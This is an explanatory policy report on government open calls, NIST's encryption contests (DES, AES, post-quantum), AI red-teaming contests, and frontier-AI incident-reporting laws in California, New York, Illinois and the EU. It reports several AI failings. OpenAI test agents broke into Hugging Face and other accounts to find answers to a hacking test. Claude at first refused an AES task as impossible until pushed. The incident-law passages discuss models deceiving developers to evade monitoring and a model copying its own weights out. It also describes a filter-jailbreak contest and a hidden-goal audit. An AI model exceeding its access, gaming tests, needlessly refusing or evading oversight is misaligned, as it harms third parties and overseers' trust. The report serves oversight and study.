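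Open calls have the advantage of speed. An agency can publish one without new legislation, get answers within two months and ask different questions the next time. Acting on the answers takes longer. Under President Biden's 2023 executive order, NIST asked for advice on testing AI. In early 2024, the think tank IAPS recommended in its *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* that developers of powerful models keep incident response plans for dangerous capabilities. NIST held its first workshop on AI incidents more than two years later.

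By then the executive order was no longer in force, and the new administration had asked the public for ideas again. A change of government can quickly make a call's conclusions irrelevant, but the comments usually stay on the public record, where later officials and researchers can use them.

### Better questions and follow-up workshops

Some of these faults come from the way officials ask questions. The US call on open-weight models had nine main questions and 52 sub-questions, and Aaronson and Moreno found that most respondents answered only a few of them. CAISI listed nine priority questions for respondents with little time and told everyone to state which questions they were answering, so that staff could compare answers to the same question.

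Officials can also invite comment on a draft. California's working group published a draft report in March 2025 with a feedback form and received over 60 submissions. Academia, industry and civil society each supplied at least a quarter of them. The final report explains how the group took the feedback into account, which gives commenters some of what notice-and-comment guarantees, though the group had no legal duty to provide it.

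Bogen and colleagues recommend that company reports mix fixed and open questions and include more numbers. The OECD could ask who decides in a high-risk situation and whether the safety team is independent of the people selling the product, rather than just accepting that a company has a process for managing risk. Companies would also state which parts of their report an outsider had audited, and when. A stricter template would make evasive answers easier to spot, but it would not ensure that answers are true, and too many questions could deter small companies from taking part.

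Workshops let officials question people with relevant knowledge. On 14 May 2026, NIST held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. Speakers included incident responders from Amazon's cloud business and the security company CrowdStrike. In the opening slides, *AI Incident Management*, NIST officials presented two planned projects, one on attacks against AI systems and the other on harm from misuse and malfunction. Participants then split into groups to discuss which parts of existing guidance had worked and which had failed.

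NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the resulting report, IR 8621, on 2 November. The findings are more practical than most written comments. Disconnecting one computer may not stop a compromised agent that can reach many other services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Investigators may also be unable to reproduce an incident, because the same system can behave differently next time. Participants wanted incident reports to follow common formats and contracts to require suppliers to notify customers and preserve evidence. They also recognized that the records investigators need, such as users' prompts, may contain sensitive information.

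NIST now plans to revise SP 800-61, its main guide to responding to security incidents, which Anthropic and Microsoft had criticised in March. The revision may include a second part on AI systems that cause harm without any attack. According to MeriTalk, NIST also plans separate voluntary principles for agents that go beyond their assigned task during training or testing. The comments were not the only reason for these plans, since the July 2025 Action Plan already included an instruction for NIST to work on AI incidents. The workshop helped turn that general instruction into a list of specific documents, but NIST has set no deadline for any of them.

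## Open competitions for encryption standards

Some of NIST's open calls are competitions to design encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. The best known produced the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in 2001, and AES still protects much of the world's web traffic and stored data.

### DES and its short key

AES replaced the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which also began with a public call. NIST's predecessor, the National Bureau of Standards, issued the call in 1973 and ended up with one candidate, from IBM. The NSA helped IBM revise the design and shorten its key. In *The AES Project*, Berson (2020) recalls that nobody released the criteria behind one crucial component, which led to speculation about a trap door.

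The short key turned out to be the real weakness. A key of k bits has 2^k possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. According to a declassified NSA history quoted in *Cryptographic competitions* (Bernstein, 2024), the agency tried to get IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. NSA staff had debated whether a public standard could stop most attackers and still be "weak enough" for a very expensive attack to succeed.

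A DES key has 56 bits, which allows about 72 quadrillion possible values. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours, after trying about a quarter of the possible values. A full search would have taken about nine days. At the same speed, trying every 128-bit key, the shortest that AES allows, would take more than 100 billion billion years.

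The NSA also helped strengthen DES against subtler attacks. But outsiders could not tell which of its changes strengthened the cipher and which weakened it, because they saw only the finished design.

### How NIST chose AES

NIST ran the search for a successor very differently. In January 1997 it announced the project and asked for comments, and in April it held a workshop on the criteria. The formal call, NIST's *Announcing Request for Candidate Algorithm Nominations for the Advanced Encryption Standard* (1997), followed in September. The algorithm had to be public and free of royalties worldwide, and NIST would open all submissions to comment. Entries had to encrypt data in blocks of 128 bits and accept keys of 128, 192 and 256 bits. NIST would judge them on security, cost (including speed and memory) and practical qualities such as flexibility and simplicity.

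NIST's *AES Development* gives the later dates. In August 1998, NIST presented 15 candidates at a public conference. Berson recalls that a rival designer in the audience found a way to break one of them, MAGENTA, during its presentation. Within a year, researchers had publicly broken five of the 15. NIST narrowed the field to five finalists (MARS, RC6, Rijndael, Serpent and Twofish), took comments on them until May 2000, and chose Rijndael that October. After another 90 days of comment on a draft, it published the standard in November 2001, almost five years after starting the process.

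The contest worked mainly because the people best able to find flaws wanted to find them. There was no prize money, but a team that broke a rival's cipher improved its own chances of winning and gained a reputation. Members of a standards committee, by contrast, have to reach consensus with the people whose text they criticise. NIST could also draw on an existing community of cryptographers, many of whom met at conferences several times a year.

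Some NSA staff badly wanted to enter the competition. The agency's leaders refused, because it was advising NIST on the candidates and an NSA entry would have destroyed trust in the result. When NIST picked a cipher by two young Belgians over three with American authors, people were surprised but not suspicious. The royalty-free rule removed another conflict of interest. A similar rule would give companies less to gain from having NIST build agent identity around their own systems.

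AES was a federal standard, binding on government agencies but voluntary for private companies, which adopted it anyway. By 2020, NIST's testing programme had validated more than 5,700 implementations. The government had not won similar acceptance for the Clipper chip of 1993, which used a secret algorithm and gave officials a way to recover users' keys. In *NIST goes public to keep federal secrets*, Jackson (2001) quotes a NIST official who contrasted vendors' rush to get AES products evaluated with those earlier "crypto escapades".

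### Dual_EC_DRBG and the 2014 review

NIST continued to develop other cryptographic standards without competitions, and one of them had a serious flaw. Encryption software uses random numbers to make keys, so an attacker who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. In 2006 NIST published a set of approved random-number generators that included Dual_EC_DRBG, which the NSA had promoted. The generator relied on two fixed points on a mathematical curve, and nobody had explained where they came from. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever chose the points could have kept a secret linking them. Anyone with that secret could predict the rest of the generator's output from a small sample.

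The generator stayed in the standard for six more years. NIST did not advise against using it until September 2013, after press reports on leaked NSA documents suggested that the NSA had planted a back door. NIST later withdrew the generator. Nobody has publicly proved that the NSA kept the secret.

NIST's outside advisory committee reviewed the agency's procedures in 2014, with reports from a panel of experts. The experts identified procedural weaknesses that had let the generator into the standard. The committee concluded that NIST could still consult the NSA but had to be able to assess and reject its advice. It also "strongly encourages" open competitions "where appropriate", in a passage Bernstein quotes. Public comment had not been enough in this case. The 2007 warning was sound and well publicised, but no rival team stood to gain by pressing it, and NIST did not act on it.

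### Late failures in the post-quantum contest

A large enough quantum computer could break the public-key encryption that most of the internet relies on. In 2016 NIST called for replacements. It received 82 submissions and accepted 69, then cut the field to 26, and later to seven finalists and eight reserves, according to NIST's *Public Calls Toward Standards & Guidelines for Crypto Primitives*.

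One finalist was Rainbow, a 2005 design for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. In February 2022 a researcher showed he could recover a secret key for its smallest version in a weekend on a laptop. That July NIST chose four algorithms to standardise and kept four more under study, including SIKE. Within weeks, researchers broke SIKE in about an hour on an ordinary computer, and a later version of the attack took 11 seconds against the largest keys. SIKE's underlying design had lasted 11 years, and Google and Cloudflare had used it in a large experiment. Because NIST had not yet standardised either scheme, the failures did little damage outside the contest.

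Bernstein (2023) counted how often this happened. By then, researchers had broken 48 percent of the 69 accepted entries, where "broken" means that the smallest version was easier to attack than AES with a 128-bit key. They had broken 25 percent of the entries that were not broken during the first round, and 36 percent of those that NIST picked for the second round. NIST appears to have chosen worse than chance, but the comparison is not entirely fair, because attackers had more reason to study entries that were still in the competition.

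The first post-quantum standards appeared in August 2024, eight years after the call. Companies again adopted post-quantum encryption without waiting for a general legal duty. Cloudflare, which handles a large share of the web, reports in *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) that most human traffic passing through it used post-quantum encryption by October 2025. Federal agencies must move their most important systems to post-quantum key exchange by the end of 2030 and to post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*.

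### How much a competition reduces risk

Bernstein is the most thorough critic of these contests. He has entered several and organised one, CAESAR, from 2013. He thinks algorithms chosen without competitions have failed more often, but objects that hardly anyone has studied how much risk a competition removes.

To show why an unbroken winner may still be weak, he imagines 1,000 designs. Researchers break 100 of them in the first three years and another 10 over the next twelve. A competition that picks at random from the 900 designs unbroken after three years has at least a 10 in 900 chance, or 1.1 percent, of choosing one that will later be broken. Cryptographers normally worry about far smaller risks. His later count of the post-quantum entries suggests that the risk is higher than 1.1 percent for new kinds of encryption.

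Competitions also tend to reward speed. Ciphers like AES repeat a scrambling step, called a round, and extra rounds provide a safety margin. By Bernstein's estimate, Serpent needed 12 rounds to resist known attacks and had 32, while Rijndael needed 8 and had 10. NIST rated Serpent's margin "high" and Rijndael's "adequate", but picked Rijndael because it was faster in software, and later designers learned to keep their margins thin.

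NIST's choice has held up so far, since nobody has published a practical attack on the full AES algorithm. A slow standard can also leave people unprotected. Bernstein acknowledges that, until 2019, Android phones that ran AES too slowly were exempt from a rule requiring encrypted storage. But the contest missed a weakness in how programmers would implement AES. NIST wrongly accepted that Rijndael's table lookups were safe from attackers who time a computer's operations. Bernstein's cr.yp.to blog (2026) cites recent bugs in software for one of the post-quantum standards as another danger that does not show up in the specification.

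His remaining objections concern the people involved. Few experts can examine these designs, and each contest creates more of them. The AES finalists had only nine months of public comment after their selection. A spy agency that stays out officially can still hire consultants to enter a weak design. CAESAR therefore required designers to explain their choices and discuss how someone could hide a weakness in their cipher. Academics also benefit from a steady supply of broken ciphers, because they can publish a paper about each one.

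### AI joins the attackers

In 2026 AI began to ease the shortage of attackers. NIST had opened a further contest in 2022, mainly to find signature schemes that do not depend on structured lattices, which three of the four algorithms it chose that year rely on. A lattice is a grid of points in many dimensions, and a structured lattice has a regular pattern that makes keys shorter but may also help an attacker. The new contest drew 50 submissions, according to PKI Consortium's *Update on the NIST standardization of additional signature schemes* (2025). Nine remained by May 2026 (NIST, *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*, 2026).

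HAWK, one of the nine, is a lattice scheme. Two months later, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on it that the company's Mythos model had found in 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. The attack cut the estimated work of breaking its smallest version from 2^64 steps to 2^38, about 67 million times fewer. According to *AI Cryptanalysis / Post-Quantum Standards*, a newsletter from the vendor Qtonic Quantum, HAWK's designers had known about the attack since June and withdrew the scheme about 17 hours after it became public.

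On 30 November Anthropic published a more surprising result, a quantum algorithm for some structured-lattice problems of the kind behind two NIST standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Its running time is quasi-polynomial, which means that for a problem of size n it grows roughly as n^(log n) instead of 2^n. If n is 1,024 and everything else is ignored, that is 2^100 instead of 2^1,024. The algorithm does not break the standards because they keep n at 256 and add more components to increase security, and because it has an enormous fixed overhead.

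The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 cryptographers, formed to assess the work. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that breaking even the smallest versions would take far more than 2^1,000 quantum operations, which makes the attack much worse than older ones that are already impractical. The panel expects the method to improve. It advises organisations to continue moving to post-quantum encryption, to combine schemes that rest on different mathematics, and to make each scheme easy to replace. It also urges NIST to standardise more varied designs, even less efficient ones.

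On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards and urged organisations to adopt them faster. This is reasonable for the key sizes in use. But Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, concluded that some of the encryption NIST had recommended is not really post-quantum in the theoretical sense, and Anthropic said its long-term confidence in structured lattices had fallen, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). NIST had prepared for this possibility by looking for alternatives since 2022, although partly through a contest it opened that then advanced HAWK.

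AI shifts the shortage of experts from finding attacks to checking them. Mythos took a week to find an improved attack on a version of AES weakened from 10 rounds to 7, and two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. They could verify the HAWK attack much more easily because they could run it and recover a key. The review group also asked AI companies to share which systems had resisted attack and how much effort they had put into attacking them. Competitions rarely collect that information because researchers seldom publish failed attacks, but it would help NIST judge whether a design remains unbroken because it is strong or because few people have tried to break it.

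Anthropic published its lattice results, so anyone could check them. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that US agencies announced two days later that AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries" affecting some encryption now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but outsiders can test that judgement only for discoveries that the companies publish.

### Which AI tasks suit a competition

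These contests produced sound standards when the organiser set the goal and criteria in advance, did not compete, and explained its decisions. They also needed several independent entries, open to inspection, and skilled rivals with enough time and motive to attack those entries. Even then, users needed a way to replace a winner that later failed.

Berson asked in 2020 whether the same approach could produce secure hot lines between nuclear powers. He did not discuss AI safety, so applying his lessons to it is an inference from the history of encryption. Encryption has three advantages that much of AI safety lacks: a fixed target, a product that anyone can examine, and a clear sign of failure.

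| Task | Is the target fixed? | Can rivals examine the entry? | Is failure clear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Yes, for decades | Yes, in full | Yes, someone finds a cheaper attack than the designers claimed |
| Testing for a defined capability | Mostly, though tests become too easy | Yes, but published questions can leak into training data | Partly, since a low score may reflect a poor attempt |
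| Defending against misuse | Partly, since models and attacks change | Only if the developer reveals its safeguards | Yes, if the forbidden output is well defined |
| Watermarking AI content | Mostly | Yes, though a public detector helps attackers | Yes, someone removes or forges the mark |
| Judging whether a model is aligned | No, people disagree on the definition | Rarely, and reading the weights does not reveal a model's goals | No, good behaviour may not last |

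Open competitions are most promising for tests of a defined capability. Anthropic and three universities have built CryptanalysisBench, which packages many ciphers so that others can measure how well a model attacks them. A recovered key proves that a model has the ability, but a failure is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it. In the AES work, Claude at first refused to attempt the problem on the grounds that progress was impossible, and it succeeded only after a researcher pushed it to look for new ideas. A competition could reward the team that gets the best results from the same model, which would give rivals a reason to expose a test that underestimates it.

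Defences against misuse also give attackers a definite target. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to get past filters meant to block help with chemical weapons. Within about a week, four people had passed all eight levels, one of them using a single jailbreak for every level. But while a good cipher stays secure when everything except the key is public, a developer that publishes its filters lets attackers practise on them in private. A successful jailbreak can also release dangerous information, so a contest should use harmless substitutes.

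Public contests have already tested watermarking, which hides a signal in AI-generated images or text. In one at the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, the winning team removed invisible marks from about 95 percent of images with little visible damage. A standard could still be useful if it made marks hard to remove or forge, but the organiser would have to decide how much resistance is enough. As with AES, much of the standard's value would come from wide adoption.

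Time is a problem for all three. A contest as long as the one for AES would outlast many generations of AI models. The winning entry should therefore be a test method or a type of safeguard that developers can apply to new models, and the organiser should expect to rerun the contest.

Alignment, meaning whether a model reliably pursues the goals its developers intend, is poorly suited to this kind of competition. A model may behave well in every test because it is aligned or because it recognises the tests, and nothing settles which in the way that recovering a key shows a cipher is broken. Researchers can plant a flaw so that they know what auditors should find. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded, while the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, did not. Such exercises can show which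 auditing methods work on planted goals, but a goal that arises by accident in training may be harder to find, and nobody would know the right answer in advance.

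## Reporting duties in frontier AI law

Three American states and the European Union have passed laws that require frontier developers to report some information about their models. A developer may have to give notice that a model exists, disclose its safety plans and risk assessments at regular intervals, or report incidents.

The EU has the clearest notice duty. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model reaches 10^25 computing operations or the developer learns that it will. New York registers companies but not their models, and California keeps no register.

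California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, centers on regular disclosure. Its text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to publish a safety framework on ten topics, from cybersecurity to the risks of internal use. If the developer materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. With each new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses.

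*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a team report from the Carnegie Endowment, explains this design. Lawmakers risk entrenching bad rules if they act early and leaving the public unprotected if they wait. SB 53 lets companies choose their own safety practices for now, in exchange for evidence that should help lawmakers write better rules later. The law's value therefore depends heavily on what the reports contain.

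| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU, AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 | From 10^25, plus others the Commission designates |
| Trigger for an incident report | "Critical safety incident" | Same definition | Same definition | "Serious incident" |
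| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | 72 hours; law enforcement also hears of imminent danger | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Content | Date, reason it qualifies, short description, whether internal use was involved | Same four items | Little more than a date and summary | Chain of events, harm, response, root cause and more |
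| Recipient | Cal OES | AI office in the financial regulator | Emergency management agency and attorney general | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The Illinois deadline comes from Particle News' *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI*, which describes the version of the bill that legislators passed. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) lists failure to report an incident among the violations that can bring a fine. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

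### Who has to report

California counts the computing used in the original training run and in every later modification. A developer that spends 0.8 × 10^26 operations on a base model and another 0.3 × 10^26 on reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards, has used 1.1 × 10^26 in total and therefore has a frontier model. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run it intends to take past the threshold.

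A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents, but SB 53's fines apply only to large ones. A start-up that raised billions from investors to train a frontier model, but had revenue of only $100 million in the previous year, could fail to report an incident without risking a fine under this law.

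### What counts as an incident

The three states define a critical safety incident identically, as Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out. Any one of four events qualifies:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this "results in death or bodily injury".
- Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
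- "Loss of control of a frontier model" causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Tests designed to provoke such behaviour do not count.

The first of these requires an injury, so the theft of a frontier model's weights is not by itself reportable under it. If a thief's use of the model killed someone a year later, the developer would have to report the theft then, long after the state could have done much about it.

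The second depends on the definition of catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be a serious crime if a human did it. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. An AI-run cyberattack that cost a hospital chain $300 million would probably not meet the definition.

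The third leaves "loss of control" undefined. It is unclear whether an agent that ignores a stop command for ten minutes would qualify, but the question only needs an answer if the agent injures someone.

Only the fourth can apply before anyone is hurt, which makes it the most useful for early warning but also the hardest to apply. Before reporting, a company has to decide whether the model was deceptive and whether its behaviour revealed a greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena object that the state needs a report to investigate those questions. They would require companies to report events that are unexpected, show advanced abilities in areas such as biology or hacking, or expose a security failure. A company could recognise most of these within a day or two.

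The EU defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four kinds of harm. The first is a death or serious harm to someone's health, so one victim is enough. The second is a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, though a lawyer could argue that a two-day blackout was not irreversible. The third is a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, which could include discrimination by a recruitment system. The fourth is serious harm to property or the environment, which does not have to reach a billion dollars in damage.

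The European definition is much broader on harm, but it has no equivalent for a model that deceives its developer without hurting anyone. The code of practice covers part of that gap because companies that sign it also agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of model weights and a model copying its own weights out of the company's systems.

### Deadlines and contents

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the code sets specific deadlines. After learning that its model was involved, a company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. It must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60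 days of resolving the incident. A company can therefore send a first report with few details while it is still dealing with the emergency, but it must explain the cause later.

California requires only one report, though a company may amend it. The 24-hour notice goes to whichever police or public safety agency suits the danger, not necessarily Cal OES. Accounts of New York's law differ on when its 72-hour deadline starts running. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* counts from when the company determines that an incident occurred, while Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported that a reasonable belief is enough. If a company reasonably believes on 1 March that an incident occurred, but confirms and reports it on 31 March, it is on time under the first reading and almost four weeks late under the second.

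The required contents of the reports differ more than the deadlines. New York's form requires the same four items as California's, according to IRMI, an insurance publisher, and a company could complete it in a paragraph. Under the European code, a company must describe the chain of events, the harm and the victims, its response, and the root cause, along with related patterns from its monitoring, such as data on near misses. Governments need this longer report to prevent further incidents, though a fast deadline is useful in an emergency.

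New York may be able to improve its reporting form without new legislation. Its financial regulator has broad powers to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), although IRMI describes enforcement by the attorney general. SB 53 gives Cal OES no comparable power to ask for more detail.

### Who else may see a report

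In California, Cal OES or the attorney general may pass an incident report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency. They must first weigh the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. The public cannot obtain the reports through a records request.

SB 53 sets tighter limits on sharing summaries of internal risk assessments. Only staff who need to know can access them, and the clause on passing reports to other bodies does not mention them. Arnold and Llerena find such limits puzzling, because a company's strongest unreleased models are the most likely source of information about national security, and federal agencies are better placed than a state emergency office to act on it. The AI Act lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with non-EU authorities that have signed a suitable agreement, so the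 US government could in principle learn about an American model from the EU.

### China's faster clocks

China has no general law on frontier AI, but it regulates companies that offer AI services to the public. Under rules from 2022 and 2023, a company whose service could influence public opinion must file details of its algorithm with the authorities and undergo a security assessment. Companies that find illegal content must remove it, correct the model and report the matter. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had to report larger cybersecurity incidents within one hour, and most other network operators within four. These deadlines are far shorter than California's. But China's reporting duties concern content and network security, so they would not clearly apply if a model deceived its developer inside a laboratory.

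### SB 53 in its first year

Cal OES has not published the number of incident reports it has received. Its first annual summary, due from January 2027, will give anonymised and combined figures. In August 2026 Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, told a hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, also reports that a Cal OES official told the hearing that a break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI company Hugging Face that summer had not met the reporting threshold. Because the threshold is so high, readers could learn little even from a published count of zero.

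The first public dispute under SB 53 was over whether OpenAI had followed its own framework. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework required extra safeguards against misbehaviour for any model with that rating, and that OpenAI had not applied them. SB 53 makes it a violation for a large developer to break its own framework, so OpenAI could be fined if it had broken commitments it made voluntarily.

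Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports OpenAI's position that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which OpenAI believed this one could not. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the company had no definitive test for such independence, only substitutes. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating, and no penalty under SB 53 is publicly known.

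OpenAI may well have been right about the model, but SB 53, like deception law, gives companies a reason to make vague promises. A company can also clarify vague wording when it releases the relevant model.

In November 2026 the attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, but the reported claims rest on older, more general laws. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes allegations of public nuisance and unfair business practices. The state wants a judge to make OpenAI change how it works and give up profits from the conduct, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), whereas SB 53 provides only for fines. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI company has found. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI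 after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the state also seeks $2,500 per violation, so the total would depend on how the court counts violations.

California is considering a stronger law. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies how to make "a range of loss-of-control incidents" reportable, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting recommendations, published on 18 November, would widen the definition of a reportable incident and cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. They would also require developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). These are only proposals, and the legislature does not return until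 7 December. The shorter deadline would do little without the wider definition, because it would apply only to incidents that companies must report.

### The federal duty that lasted 15 months

The first American reporting duty for frontier models came from a federal executive order, which President Biden issued in October 2023. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president direct industry for national defence and collect information about it. The order told the Commerce Department to make companies report their plans, their protection of the weights and the results of their safety tests if they were training, or planned to train, models using more than 10^26 operations. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters as well.

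In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make the reports routine. Every quarter, a company would have had to tell the bureau about any covered training planned for the next six months, then answer the bureau's questions within 30 days. The bureau expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies and estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of work for one person.

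Under the rule, the government would have learned about a model before training began, which no American law now requires. The rule never took effect. Critics had argued that Congress passed the Defense Production Act to secure military supplies, not to supervise software, but no court had to decide the point because President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

The voluntary White House commitments of July 2023 outlived the executive order that followed three months later. A new president can cancel a predecessor's instructions to the Commerce Department but cannot withdraw a company's public promise. Companies can rewrite their own pledges, however, which makes that durability less valuable. The episode is also better evidence against relying on executive orders than against relying on statutes. The order's threshold of 10^26 operations survived because California, New York and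 Illinois adopted it.

### Federal bills and the future of the state laws

Congress has not replaced the 2023 duty. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. A suspension would end reports to the states just as New York and Illinois begin to receive them, so its effect on oversight would depend largely on whether a federal law required at least as much information in return.

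A 2025 Senate bill from Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would go further by making developers submit their most advanced systems to an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy. Developers would have to hand over information on request, including a model's code and weights, and could not deploy a system without complying. The minimum fine would be $1 million a day, which is the most California can seek for an entire violation. Any power to block releases, including the one Anthropic wants written into law, depends on early notice.

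SB 53 already allows federal incident-reporting rules to gradually replace California's. Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting rules are at least roughly as strict as the state's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal text instead, and if it fails to do so, it violates SB 53. Since guidance counts, a voluntary document from NIST could become enforceable in California against any company that opted in. Illinois has a similar clause, but according to Wilson Sonsini, a federal standard must also match the state's rules on risk assessment and independent audits.

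Congress could override the states' laws, and SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

### What critics object to

Trade groups opposed the state bills mainly because of the burden. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *California, New York Could Become First States to Enact Laws*, an official at the Software & Information Industry Association called California's bill "overly prescriptive and burdensome" and its reporting mandates vague. The complaint about vagueness is fair, since it is hard to say when a model has been deceptive. The objection to the burden is weaker, because training a covered model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, the heaviest duties apply only to companies with over $500 million in revenue, and an incident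 report has four items. The European reports take more work, but staff would have to establish most of the same facts to fix the problem. Arnold and Llerena suggest reducing the burden further by asking for a simple notice during an emergency and the details afterwards.

Duplication is a more serious complaint. One incident could require separate reports to California, New York, two offices in Illinois and the European AI Office. In an August 2025 letter, OpenAI asked Governor Newsom to treat companies as complying with state rules if they followed comparable federal or international ones (Lehane, 2025). SB 53 accepts federal equivalents for incident reporting but not the European code. The three states use identical definitions, which removes some of the work, and a company can meet the shortest deadline everywhere. A year after its letter, OpenAI was asking California to strengthen SB 53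 (Chen, 2026).

Developers also worry about their trade secrets. In December 2025, xAI sued to block a different California law, which requires companies to disclose information about their training data, and called it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). SB 53 requires much less disclosure. Companies may remove trade secrets from the documents they publish if they describe what kind of information they removed and why, and they must keep the full version for five years. This protects companies well, but they could just as easily redact embarrassing results.

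The last objection is that a fixed amount of computing is a poor measure of danger. When Newsom vetoed an earlier and stricter bill in 2024, he warned that small models could be "equally or even more dangerous". This objection grows stronger each year as better training methods let developers get the same abilities from fewer operations. Defenders answer that a company can estimate its computing before training starts but can measure a model's abilities only once the model exists. A test based on abilities would also depend on how hard the developer looked for them.

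A computing threshold is a reasonable way to decide who must report, as long as someone keeps it up to date. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and consider whether outsiders could verify who is covered, but only the legislature can change them. The European Commission can adjust its threshold without a new law, and can designate a model below the threshold if it is about as capable as models above the threshold.

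## The 2026 AI agent incidents and who had to report them

Between May and August 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were training or testing broke into, flooded or otherwise misused other organisations' computer systems. California's SB 53 and the EU's reporting duties were in force throughout, although the European AI Office could not impose fines until August. The incidents tested whether either law would bring such events to a government's attention, and what companies would disclose if neither did.

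### The Hugging Face timeline

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) adds that the company had told law enforcement and did not know which AI model had powered the attack. Other victims of AI agents often won't know which model was involved either. They can describe the damage, but usually only the developer can connect it to a particular model and test.

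OpenAI made that connection public on 21 July. OpenAI (2026) said its agents had been taking a test of hacking ability and had looked for the answers in Hugging Face's database. A week later, it disclosed that the agents had also entered four accounts on other services. It also said that the most capable model involved, which it had first called "pre-release", was a research prototype it had never intended to release. First reports often need this kind of correction, but SB 53 does not require a follow-up report.

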